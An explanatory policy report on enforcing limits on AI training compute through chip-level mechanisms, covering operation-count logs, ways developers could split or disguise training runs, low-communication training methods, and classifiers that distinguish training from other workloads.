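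Shutting chips down at random doesn't help much either. If every chip had a one-in-10,000 chance of shutting down during the run, the small run would almost certainly finish undisturbed. The large run would lose about eight of its 80,000 chips, but operators of large clusters routinely replace failed chips.

In most large runs, chips exchange gradients constantly, so the numbers that reach a chip do depend on the others. But the chip has no record of what those numbers would have been in a smaller run. Petrie and Aarne note that each accelerator in isolation may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications. (An average over more examples is less noisy, so a chip might estimate how many examples went into a gradient. But a small developer can also average over many examples by working through them slowly, and a large one can add noise.)

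### Which premises a designer could reject

The argument has five premises. A designer could reject any of them, at a cost:

| Premise | How a designer could reject it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The chip uses only built-in facts and its own measurements | Let chips trust signed statements from other chips | The rule is no longer local |
| The maker cannot build in anything that prevents the large run | Build in a list of partners, as in a fixed set | Groups can still train separately and combine their results later |
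| The owner can give the chip the same programs and data in both runs | Restrict or delay the data that enters the chip | Ordinary users face the same restrictions |
| The rule must permit the small run | Cap every chip tightly enough to stop both runs | Chips wear out their allowance within weeks or months |
| The combined system counts as one large model | Treat its parts as separate models | The limit fails if the parts work well together |

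Trusting signed statements gains the most, because it makes a true total possible for any run whose chips exchange data.

### Attaching the count to the data

In the simplest scheme using signed statements, each chip would sign its operation count and send it to a regulator, who would add up the counts. O'Gara and colleagues call this compute accounting. They warn that the regulator also has to know which chips were in the cluster, because a developer could otherwise report only some of them.

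Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to use 80 per cent of its data centre to serve customers and 20 per cent for training, when all of it is working on one large training run. A developer could also describe successive stages of one run as unrelated runs.

The proposed solution is to attach operation counts to the data. A chip contributes to a run only if the results of its work reach other chips, either directly or through what computer scientists Chandy and Misra call a process chain, in which messages pass from one processor to the next. If every message also contains the relevant operation counts, the counts reach every chip that the work reaches. The owner can still block a message, but that also blocks the data.

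The method requires an interlock on every accelerator, so that no data can enter or leave without passing the guarantee processor. It also requires encrypted links, set up as in the previous section, so that the owner cannot edit the counts on the way. The procedure is:

1. The owner turns each accelerator off for long enough to erase its memory, then turns it on again.
2. The interlock generates a new session ID and sets the count for that session to zero.
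3. As the accelerator works, the interlock updates the count, using one of the methods described earlier.
4. When the accelerator sends data to another, the interlock puts its entire log in front of the data. The log lists every session whose work could have influenced the data, with an operation count for each.
5. The receiving interlock reads this log and adds any sessions that are missing from its own. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

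The restart in step 1 clears the accelerator's memory, which could otherwise contain results from before the count began. The new ID is needed because in step 5 other chips keep only the highest count for each ID. If a chip performed 5,000 operations in one session and 3,000 in the next under the same ID, the other chips would record 5,000 instead of 8,000.

The total for any piece of data is the sum of the counts in its log. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could enforce a limit by blocking any operation that would take the total above it. If the 80,000 chips in the example trained together in the usual way, exchanging gradients, their logs would reach 10^26 after about 36 days, and the chips would stop.

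No regulator has to take part while this happens. When results leave the cluster, the interlock can sign a certificate containing either the whole log or only a statement that the total was below a certain number. The statement alone keeps the details of the run private, but the full log is more useful if someone later combines the results with others.

### Why a single total is not enough

Petrie and Aarne use an example with two accelerators to explain the problem with sending one running total instead of a log. Chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. Chip B performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. The correct total is 3,000.

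| Event | With a single total | With a log for each session |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A has 2,000 | A has {A: 2,000} |
| B receives A's result and performs 1,000 | B has 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 | B has {A: 2,000, B: 1,000} |
| A receives B's result | A has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | A has {A: 2,000, B: 1,000}, a total of 3,000 |

With a single total, A cannot distinguish its own 2,000 operations from the other 1,000 in the 3,000 that B reported. The error also grows with every exchange. If A and B kept passing the result back and forth without doing any more work, the total would rise to 8,000, then 13,000, and would pass 10^26 after just over a hundred more messages. Chips in a real training run exchange data far more than a hundred times.

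Keeping the larger of two totals, instead of adding them, would cause the opposite error, an undercount. If 10,000 chips each performed 1,000 operations and then pooled their results, the total would be 1,000 instead of 10 million. Within one session, however, keeping the higher count is always correct, because the count can only rise and the higher figure already includes the lower one.

The log counts all the work that could have influenced the data, whether or not it did. If a chip spends a week forecasting the weather and then joins a training run without a restart, that week's operations count toward the model's total. The log can also miss work whose results are never sent. Petrie and Aarne mention failed attempts to generate reasoning examples for training a model. If 1,000 chips try to solve a problem and only the ten that succeed send their answers, the log may omit the work of the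 other 990, even though it was part of the search.

### The cost of keeping a log

Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 bytes for the count, enough for counts up to about 8 × 10^28. A log of a million sessions takes about 30 megabytes. A record of every operation, at the rate of 10 kilobytes per second per chip mentioned earlier, would grow by a gigabyte every second for 100,000 chips, and each guarantee processor would have to store all of it.

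The 30-megabyte log accompanies every message. Petrie and Aarne consider its size insignificant beside the gigabytes that accelerators typically send one another, which is reasonable for large transfers. But some ways of dividing a model involve many small messages, and on a network link of 50 gigabytes per second, the log alone would take 0.6 milliseconds to send with each one. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate devices could shorten the log by summarising the counts for groups of chips. According to Ansari, the literature has not yet addressed how much performance a chip would lose if all its data had to pass through a guarantee processor.

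The log can also go out of date during a long transfer if the interlock sends it first while the accelerator is still calculating the rest of the data. Petrie and Aarne propose that the interlock add a margin to the logged count for the operations it expects during the transfer, and stop the transfer if the accelerator exceeds that margin. The interlock would also hold back incoming data until the transfer finished, so that other chips' work could not affect the output without being counted. The margin does not build up over a long run, because the receiving chips keep the highest count for each session instead of adding successive counts.

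A single altered interlock could also falsify the log it handles. It could receive gradients from thousands of chips, delete their entries, and forward the average with only its own count attached. As with fixed sets, an attacker might need to alter only one chip in each group.

### The history of incoming data

Every training run needs data from outside the cluster, and the results of another computation can be hidden in that data. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP laundering.

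A developer could train a model until its log approached 10^26, save the weights and restart every chip. Reloading the weights with their certificate would carry over the old counts, but a dishonest developer could discard the certificate and load the weights as if they were part of the training text, and the log would start again from zero. Two clusters could also train together by sending each other gradients disguised as ordinary data.

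A chip can measure the size of a file, but the size reveals little about whether the file contains model weights. DeepSeek's V3 model takes up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, and its training text takes up about 59 terabytes, assuming roughly four bytes per token. Hiding the whole model in that text would add about 1 per cent to the data. Examining the contents may not help either, because the owner can encode the weights to look like other data and decode them inside the cluster.

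Petrie and Aarne propose several remedies, some of which need an outside party:

| Remedy | What it targets | Outside party |
|---|---|---|
| Audited hash | Any computation hidden in the data | An auditor who inspects the data |
| Delay of months | A large run divided into successive stages | An auditor or a public blockchain to show the data's age |
| Delay of seconds | Separate clusters that train together | None |
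| Allowance for small inputs | Gradual accumulation of unexplained data | None |

#### Audits

To support an audit, the interlock logs the hash and size of each outside file. An auditor separately inspects the data, perhaps by tracing the sources of a random sample, and signs the data's hash if people appear to have written it. Anyone can then check that the two hashes match. If disguised weights made up 1 per cent of the documents, a random sample of 500 would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one, though the auditor would still have to recognise it.

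This remedy gives up some of the privacy that made on-chip enforcement attractive, because the auditor sees at least part of the training data. Developers who deliberately train on text written by other models would also need certificates for the computation that produced it, or an exemption from the rule that the data must be written by people.

#### Delays

Enforcing a delay doesn't require judging the data's contents. The interlock accepts a file only if its hash already existed a set time ago. An auditor could sign a statement confirming this, or the developer could publish the hash on a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to alter.

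In Petrie and Aarne's example, the chips stop at 10^26 operations and outside data has to be three months old. They calculate that a developer who wanted to reach 10^27 by restarting from saved weights would need ten restarts and at least 30 months. (Strictly, ten stages have only nine gaps between them, so the waiting takes 27 months and the computing takes up the rest.)

How much this matters depends on how fast other developers increase their training compute. If frontier training compute keeps doubling every six months, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a developer who needed 30 months for the same increase would fall behind, but not hopelessly. The gap would then widen quickly, because each three-month wait adds only another 10^26 operations. Reaching 10^28 operations this way would take about 25 years, compared with 40 months at the frontier's current pace.

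A chip with a tamper-protected clock and some permanent storage could arguably enforce the delay locally, without an auditor or a blockchain. It would record a file's hash when the file first arrived, then refuse to process the file for three months. But a replacement chip would have no record of the file, so it would have to either wait three months itself or rely on a signed statement from another chip.

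Petrie and Aarne think that even a delay of seconds could meaningfully slow clusters that try to train together in parallel. The interlock could create this delay by holding outside data in its own buffer. The buffer need not be large if the data is text. DeepSeek's run read about 13 megabytes of text per second across the whole cluster, so five seconds' worth would be about 63 megabytes.

Such a short delay would do little to slow low-communication training, though. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. An extra five seconds would lengthen that interval by 0.2 per cent.

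#### Small inputs

People who use a finished model can't wait three months for their questions to reach it, so Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of data in without an explanation or a significant delay. The interlock would keep a running total to prevent these from adding up to a large amount.

That total might grow quickly. At full speed, Scher and Thiergart's 128-chip pod would take in about 2.7 terabytes of users' text a year, more than three times the size of Llama 3.1's weights. An allowance large enough for a year of ordinary use would therefore also let in a frontier model. Resetting the total at each restart would help honest operators, but dishonest ones could then bring in a model piece by piece if they could store the pieces between restarts.

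### Models trained in separate parts

In the original example of 10,000 servers, the servers exchange no data during training, so no log records a large total. Whether this is a serious loophole depends on how well separately trained parts work together.

A mixture of experts is the most familiar model made of parts. It contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of input to one or more of them. Developers usually train the experts together but can train them separately. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a chip would have no straightforward way to detect that the network it is training is only one expert in a larger system.

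They reply that smaller experts make the whole system perform worse and should, intuitively, limit how intelligent it can be. Regulators could then compensate by lowering the limits.

#### What the experiments found

Several small experiments suggest that dividing the work reduces model quality little or not at all when total computation is the same. *No Need to Talk* (2024) trained 32 experts of 335 million parameters each, with very little communication between them. The combined model had a perplexity of 9.07 (perplexity measures error in predicting text). A single model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with about the same number of operations, scored slightly worse, at 9.11.

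Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, trained experts independently on separate datasets and combined them without joint training. The combined model outperformed a standard mixture of experts trained with the same number of operations and no data restrictions. If these results held for frontier models, the computation counted against a limit on each part would be far less than the total used to train the combined model.

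Some evidence also supports the reply that small parts limit the whole. In *KALAVAI*, Kumaresan (2026) trained three specialists of 410 million parameters each, on code, science and fiction, and combined them with a router. The combination was about level with a single 410-million-parameter model trained on all three subjects with the same total computation, and had 7.7 per cent lower error than the best specialist. A single model with about 3.5 times as many parameters did better, with 10.9 per cent lower error than that specialist.

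These models are all tiny by frontier standards. Even if the 1.3-billion-parameter model had been trained on two trillion tokens, that would have taken about 1.6 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/6,000 of 10^26. So the experiments cannot settle how much a system of much larger experts would lose.

#### The parts have to fit together

Separately trained experts don't automatically combine well. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) found that merging the weights of fully specialised experts fails because the experts diverge too much during training. Its solution is to train each expert on a mixture of subjects that favours one subject.

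A router can avoid some of this trouble by keeping the experts intact. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started from a 7-billion-parameter model and trained separate experts in mathematics, code, tool use and safety. Developers can train such experts on different hardware and at different times. With a router, the combined experts averaged 49.1 across seven test categories, compared with 50.5 for retraining one model on everything. Averaging the weights of separately trained models scored at most 36.9.

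*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a large model trained with a version of this method. Its developers trained separate experts from one base model, for areas such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to imitate all of them. A log would cover this final stage if the experts' weights arrived with their certificates.

The operations used to train the shared base model appear in the log of every expert that starts from it. This reduces how much further each expert can train, but the system as a whole can still exceed the limit. If the limit is 10^26 operations and a developer spends 5 × 10^25 on the base, it can then train 20 experts for another 5 × 10^25 each. No log exceeds 10^26, but the whole system has used 1.05 × 10^27.

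#### Detecting the assembled system

If the developer loaded all 20 experts into one cluster with their certificates, the combined log would show the full total and the interlocks could block them from running. The developer could avoid this by assembling the system on chips without interlocks. Petrie and colleagues think this is unlikely to gain more than a further tenfold increase in computation would, and suggest setting conservative limits on which results may leave the protected chips. If that suggestion is taken literally, a regulator that wanted to prevent the equivalent of a 10^26-operation run might have to stop models trained with more than 10^25 operations from leaving those chips.

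The developer could also leave each expert in its own protected cluster and have an ordinary computer send each question to the right expert. Each cluster would receive only short text, which would fall within the allowance for small inputs.

One remedy from Petrie and colleagues is to require an authenticated connection between the model and an individual human user. This would prevent a developer from secretly routing questions among experts or presenting one model's output to another as if a person had written it. It would also hinder AI agents, which routinely pass text from one model to another for legitimate reasons.

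They also suggest that developers report basic facts about their training runs and what each model is for. A regulator could then look for signs of a divided run, such as many similar runs at the same time. The reports would need to cover every data centre involved because, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, a run divided among several cloud providers is hard to detect unless the providers share information.

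## Splitting a run across many chips under the limit

A limit on each chip or pod restricts the size of a training run only if something also restricts the number of chips or pods, or the data they exchange. If each pod may perform L operations and a developer has m pods, the total can reach m × L. Lowering L forces the developer to use more pods for the same run, but it does not cap the total.

The research group Open Athena began training a model called Marin 535B-A23B in August 2026. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, describes a plan to train it for about three months on 18 trillion tokens. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reports that the run uses 11 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks and needs about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP per rack, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP per rack would not affect the run, even though its total is nearly three times that figure. About 400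 racks, each doing the same amount of computation, would reach 10^26 FLOP.

A fixed set adds the missing restriction by slowing the links between pods. This works only as long as training depends on fast links, and researchers have spent years reducing that dependence.

### Training with fewer exchanges

Ordinary data-parallel training, in which groups of chips average their gradients at every step, is impractical over slow links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would require about 235,000 gradient exchanges. Each would take about eight days over a typical home connection, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

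Low-communication training makes the exchanges rarer. DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, is the basis of most current methods. It works in rounds:

1. All M groups start from the same weights, θ.
2. Each group trains separately for H steps on its own share of the data and ends with its own weights, θₘ.
3. Each group calculates its overall change, Δₘ = θₘ − θ.
4. The groups average their changes: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / M.
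5. A second optimiser uses this average to update θ, and the next round starts from the result.

The second optimiser uses momentum, meaning it carries over part of the direction of earlier rounds. This gives much better models than adding the plain average.

Suppose each exchange in ordinary training sends S bytes, at 16 bits per value. If the groups exchange once every H steps and use b bits per value, the average becomes

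S × b / (16 × H)

bytes per step. With H = 100 and 4-bit values, that is a 400th of the original, the same saving that *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) reports for an improved version.

The basic method reduces the average traffic but not the peak, because each group still sends changes for the whole model at once. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments, sends them at different times, and lets the chips keep working during the transfers.

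### What the division costs

Groups that train separately diverge because each adapts to its own examples, and the average of several good models is not necessarily a good model. A larger H gives the groups longer to diverge, but the chips spend less time waiting for exchanges. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) found that a larger H improved the use of the chips but worsened the model.

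The number of groups matters too. From the results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI concludes that going from one group to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, so the developer needs 1.5 times as much for the same quality. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, M groups need

1.5^(log₈ M)

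times the compute of a single group. For 10,000 groups, that is about six times. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation naive, and nobody has trained a large model with anything like that many groups.

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) partly tested it by training a model of 178 million parameters with up to 128 groups and 30 steps between exchanges. Even with an improved averaging method, the model's prediction error at 128 groups was 9.7 per cent higher than under ordinary training.

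Prediction error may also understate the damage. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), Acker, Becker and colleagues used DiLoCo with eight groups to train a chatbot of about 550 million parameters. After all its training stages, it scored 24.7 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25. The same chatbot trained the ordinary way scored 33.0. A version that used DiLoCo only for the first stage and ordinary training afterwards scored 24.5. Acker and colleagues expect the effect to be smaller in larger models, though still noticeable.

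#### Decoupled DiLoCo

The most thorough recent tests are more favourable to the method. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that all groups of chips exchange data at the same time. Each group sends fragments of its model to a central program, which waits briefly and then combines the fragments that have arrived. If a group fails, the others continue, and the failed group catches up when it returns.

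Eight groups exchanged each fragment once every 24 steps. A model of 5 billion parameters, trained this way on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.8 on image benchmarks, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for ordinary training. Models of up to 9 billion parameters also matched their ordinarily trained counterparts. However, these averages are fairly coarse and could hide a modest loss of efficiency.

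The design was mainly meant to cope with hardware failures. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the divided system spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary training that could adjust to failures. The groups can also use different generations of chip, and extra groups can join partway through. Companies therefore have reasons to improve these methods that are unrelated to slow links or regulation, and rule-makers should expect the methods to keep improving.

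### How far the completed runs have got

Google DeepMind (2026) used the decoupled method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who could join and leave without permission. The model was broadly competitive with conventionally trained models of similar scale.

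Both runs are well below the legal thresholds unless they used extraordinary amounts of text. At six operations per parameter per token, training a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 would take 23 trillion tokens, and reaching 10^26 would take ten times as many.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed pretraining runs conducted over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of its estimate for the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute in such runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up with frontier models after about five and a half years, in 2031. Covenant-72B has since raised the record for internet runs, but probably not by enough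 to change these conclusions.

Epoch AI doubts that the trend will last that long, because volunteers would have to assemble an enormous number of chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, enough to buy an AI site capable of a run of 3 × 10^27 operations.

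#### Links between data centres

*A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, November 2026) tests how good a link has to be by simulating four sites that train one model through a central hub over long-distance optical fibre. Sending 5 bits per value instead of 16 tripled the number of updates that a 1,000-kilometre link could carry. Sites could miss 2 per cent of the rounds with little harm, and missing 10 per cent raised the final error by only about 2.4 per cent. But errors in the few bits that set the scale for each block of values could ruin the whole run.

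These figures come from a model with 22,000 parameters, which is tiny even by research standards. Reddy also trained a language model with 70 million parameters, which tolerated 1 bit per value, but only early in training. The same setting failed on the smaller model once it was fully trained. The study is weak evidence about frontier models, but it suggests that rule-makers should not count on unreliable or slightly noisy links to prevent joint training.

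### Will this defeat link limits?

Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that no core technical obstacle to volunteer training remains. Pluralis develops methods for this kind of training, so it has a stake in their success. Epoch AI has no such stake and agrees that bandwidth is unlikely to limit these runs, but it has doubts about the supply of chips.

Those doubts offer little reassurance to anyone designing a link limit. The thousandfold gap mostly reflects how few chips volunteers have, whereas a link limit is aimed at companies and governments that may have 100,000 of them and don't need to recruit anyone. The limit's effectiveness against these owners depends on how much efficiency they lose by keeping the chips in separate pods.

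Large developers are also moving towards training across several sites for their own reasons. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that five gigawatts of power is hard to find in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* finds a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites feasible, though it expects developers to build bigger single sites first. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre. It adds that low-communication methods change how developers can use chips but don't reduce the number they need. The largest chip owners can also adopt any improvement, so they would probably keep their lead.

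#### Loose limits and tight ones

Whether a run can be split across pods depends heavily on how tight the bandwidth limit is. In the Llama example from the section on cluster size, conventional training needed 131 gigabytes per second in and out of each 128-chip pod. A 400-fold reduction brings this down to about 330 megabytes per second. A limit of 1 gigabyte per second for each pod would allow that much traffic, so a limit that loose now looks obsolete.

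The tighter proposal, 1 megabit per second, already includes a 10,000-fold allowance for better methods. Scher and Thiergart reached the 10,000-fold figure by multiplying two results. Groups could train for about 100 steps between exchanges, and one method compressed gradients 117-fold without harming the model, although its developers had tested it on fine-tuning and not on training from scratch.

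At 1 megabit per second, a pod would need about 19 days to send one set of changes for the Llama model at 4 bits per value. With hundredfold compression, it would need 18 hours, enough time for an unrestricted pod to complete about 10,000 training steps. That is 20 times the longest interval in the DiLoCo experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite, 500 steps on a model of 150 million parameters. They think further progress is unlikely to close the gap between the data training needs and the text users send, but that the limit may have to change over time.

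A twentyfold margin is substantial but not permanent, and a limit built into the circuitry has to last for years. No link limit can prevent the extreme case described in the previous section, where separately trained modules don't need to exchange data until the end.

The efficiency loss is a partial defence. If a run split across 10,000 groups needed six times the compute, a split run of 10^26 operations would produce a model about as good as an ordinary run of 1.7 × 10^25. The developer would pay for six times as many chip-hours, a heavy cost for a company but perhaps not for a determined state.

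### Stages that need less contact

Link limits work best against pretraining, the first and most communication-heavy stage. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful approaches more likely.

Generating the attempts is much of the work, and chips can do it almost independently. Each group of chips needs a recent copy of the model and sends back only text. The copy can be a few updates old, so the chips can keep working while the next version is sent. More than 800 machines or clusters contributed to INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, and generation used about four times as much compute as updating the model, according to Epoch AI. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cites tests in which INTELLECT-2 did slightly worse than the model it started from, though dividing the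 work may not have been the cause.

A limit on outgoing data alone would hardly slow this kind of training, because the large transfers are incoming. A limit of 1 megabit per second in both directions would make frequent updates impossible, because a 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per value would take about six days to arrive.

Scher and Thiergart raise a related concern about synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes to train another. If most of the compute went into generating that text, a limit on exchanges between pods would not restrict most of the work.

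### Possible responses

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes that developers could evade compute rules by dividing a run, and recommends countermeasures that include chip tracking, protection for whistleblowers and thresholds for a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Only some of the available responses can work inside a chip:

| Response | What it restricts | Local? | Main weakness |
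|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller pods or lower caps | The work each unit can do | Yes | The developer can add more units |
| Slower links between pods | Exchange between units | Yes, if the chips apply the limit | Better training methods need less exchange |
| Less memory in each pod | The size of model a pod can train alone | Yes, in a fixed set | It also restricts the models that ordinary users can run |
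| Chip registry | The number of units each owner has | No | Some existing chips have no known owner |
| Inspections | Undeclared links and sites | No | Small sites are hard to find |

#### Smaller pods

Making pods smaller achieves little by itself. Halving their size doubles the number of groups in a run, and on the trend above, each doubling raises the compute needed by only about 14 per cent. Everyone who uses the pods to run finished models also loses some efficiency. Scher and Thiergart suggest that this work may be most efficient with around 128 chips.

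#### Less memory

A memory limit has more effect, because in basic DiLoCo every group must hold the whole model. A common training set-up needs 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state (Wojdyla 2026, *Expert parallelism at hero scale*). Marin's 535 billion parameters therefore take up almost 8 tebibytes, while an Nvidia B200 chip has 185 gibibytes available. At least 44 chips would have to share one copy, before allowing for intermediate results.

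A pod with V bytes of memory can thus train a model of at most about V/16 parameters by itself. For 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, that is 80 billion parameters. A developer spending 10^26 operations on a model of that size would need about 208 trillion tokens, more than 11 times Marin's supply, and each additional trillion would improve the model less. A pod of 128 H100s could train a model of up to 640 billion parameters, so memory would be a much weaker constraint.

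Running a finished model takes less memory than training it. At 16 bits per value, the weights need only 2 bytes per parameter, so the 16-chip pod could run a model several times larger than any it could train. The ratio can change if owners choose number formats and optimisers that use less memory.

Developers can also divide the model itself among groups. Macrocosmosai's *Orion-100B* explains that in the data-parallel approach, the participant with the least memory limits the size of the model. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed eight B200s, which cost about $50 an hour. Dividing the model reduces the memory each group needs, but the groups must pass intermediate results to one another for every token. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis compressed these results by up to 100 times and trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way.

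Memory and link limits reinforce each other, because a developer who gets around the memory limit by dividing the model across pods has to send more data between them, where the link limit applies.

Limiting memory speed is less promising for this purpose, although *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests that export controls could take it into account. Generating a reply depends more on memory speed than training does, so slower memory would hurt ordinary users most. It would also slow the generation stage of reinforcement learning, which may be a reason to consider a limit.

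#### Registries and inspections

A registry records how many chips each owner has, which a chip cannot measure itself. With that count, a regulator can use a cap on each chip to calculate a maximum for each owner, although several owners could still pool their chips. However, a registry brings back the central records that the proposal in the flexHEG memo was meant to make unnecessary.

Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines. Existing chips are harder to account for. Public research has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, and hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner.

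As sites become smaller, the first part of such a system to fail is finding hidden ones. Satellites can reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Dividing a large run among several sites makes this worse because each site can be small. Scher and Thiergart warn that a regulator may be unable to exempt data centres with only hundreds or a few thousand chips.

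Link limits on the pods would still make inspection easier, because inspectors could confirm without seeing a pod's code, data or models that its outside connection was too slow for joint training. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips with a built-in fixed set would take three to five years, longer than network equipment with such limits.

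## Why a chip cannot tell what a workload is for

Limits on operations, pods and links apply to a weather forecast as strictly as to a forbidden training run. A rule that restricted only one kind of work would not affect other users, but the chip would have to distinguish that work from the rest.

How well a chip can enforce a rule without outside information depends on what the rule covers. A chip can detect its own operations, such as multiplying two matrices of a certain size. It can use their pattern to estimate whether the job is training a model, running a finished one (inference), or something unrelated to AI, such as a physics simulation. But it has no information about the purpose of the job or whom the job serves.

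### The same arithmetic for any purpose

Suppose a hospital trains a network to find tumours in scans, and an arms manufacturer trains the same network to find vehicles in drone footage. If their images are the same size and they choose the same settings, their chips perform the same multiplications in the same order and exchange the same amounts of data, differing only in the numbers they process.

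The numbers don't help much, because their meaning is stored elsewhere. A language model receives text as a series of token numbers, and the table that matches each number to a word fragment is normally on the host computer. An owner could shuffle that table before training, and the model would learn just as well. (Someone with enough of the text could break such a simple code by counting how often each number occurs. A harder code would resist that but might also make the text harder to learn from.)

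A chip could not determine a workload's purpose even if it could read the data. A model trained on chemistry papers could help a drug company or a weapons programme, and its developer may not decide who gets it until long after training has finished.

Rules about purpose therefore depend on information from people. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests that cloud companies check their customers' identities and ask them to declare their intended use. It concludes that a provider currently can't verify details such as the training data without seeing the customer's code or data. That is a problem for rules like the one in the revoked US order that set separate reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

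To limit military use, Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors could release a civilian model only to approved devices in known civilian data centres. This controls where the model can run, but someone outside the chip has to decide which devices to approve.

### How training differs from inference

A chip can more easily detect whether a job is training or inference than what the job is for, because inference needs only the forward pass through the network. Training also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, and an optimiser update, which changes the weights.

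Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the optimiser update distinguishes training most clearly. Memory speed limits this step, so the arithmetic units are less busy and the chip's power briefly dips. In large runs, power also falls whenever the chips stop to exchange gradients, roughly once a second. Inference has no such regular pattern because requests arrive and finish at different times.

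Memory use and traffic between chips also help distinguish training from inference, because training needs much more memory per parameter and its gradient exchanges make distinctive patterns on the links between chips. Ansari cites a RAND analysis that uses the share of multiply-accumulate operations among all instructions to separate AI from other work.

Energy use is only an indirect clue to whether a chip is running training or inference. Training takes about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, and disguising the workload can't remove that difference. But a power reading doesn't show how many tokens the chip processed, so training on one token could use as much energy as inference on three.

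A classifier combines such clues to predict a job's type. To build one, researchers record many jobs of known types and summarise each recording, for example by its average power and the strength of any regular cycle. A program then learns which combinations of these values distinguish the types. Several of the studies below use a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the summary and predicts a type, and the forest outputs the most common prediction. A chip could in principle run such a classifier on its own measurements, which would make the resulting rule local.

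### The 95 per cent figure

Ansari reports that classifiers trained on data from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster, identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but the original experiment did not measure that.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, ran and labelled 3,430 training jobs on Nvidia V100 chips, covering ten families of neural network and 26 variants. For each GPU they recorded seven quantities, including memory use, temperature and power. From these recordings, their best classifier identified the variant correctly 93 per cent of the time. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised this to just over 95 per cent by summarising each whole recording instead of using a single minute of it.

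All the labelled jobs were AI training, so the classifier never had to distinguish training from inference or simulation. The result shows that ordinary readings contain a lot of detail about a job, but it gives no error rate for detecting training.

The score may also be too high. Jobs that ran on several GPUs produced several recordings each, 19,481 in total. The random split into training and test data apparently did not keep recordings from the same job together, so the test data may have included near-copies of recordings used to train the classifier.

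Heim and colleagues describe the figure correctly and caution that researchers mostly generated such data themselves, with more uniform software and datasets than a real data centre would have. They add that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if false alarms went to a regulator.

### Tests against disguised training

In April 2026, Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested these classifiers against deliberate evasion. Three studies published later that year did so.

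In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to detect ML training from nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs of workloads, including cryptocurrency mining, video processing and scientific computing, on nine GPU models. Over five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to detect them. In the last round, the evading side could study how the classifier worked.

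Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, then 680 recordings of disguised training. The probe took 10 million readings a second, but accuracy hardly fell at about 40,000 a second, a rate that a sensor inside a chip could presumably reach.

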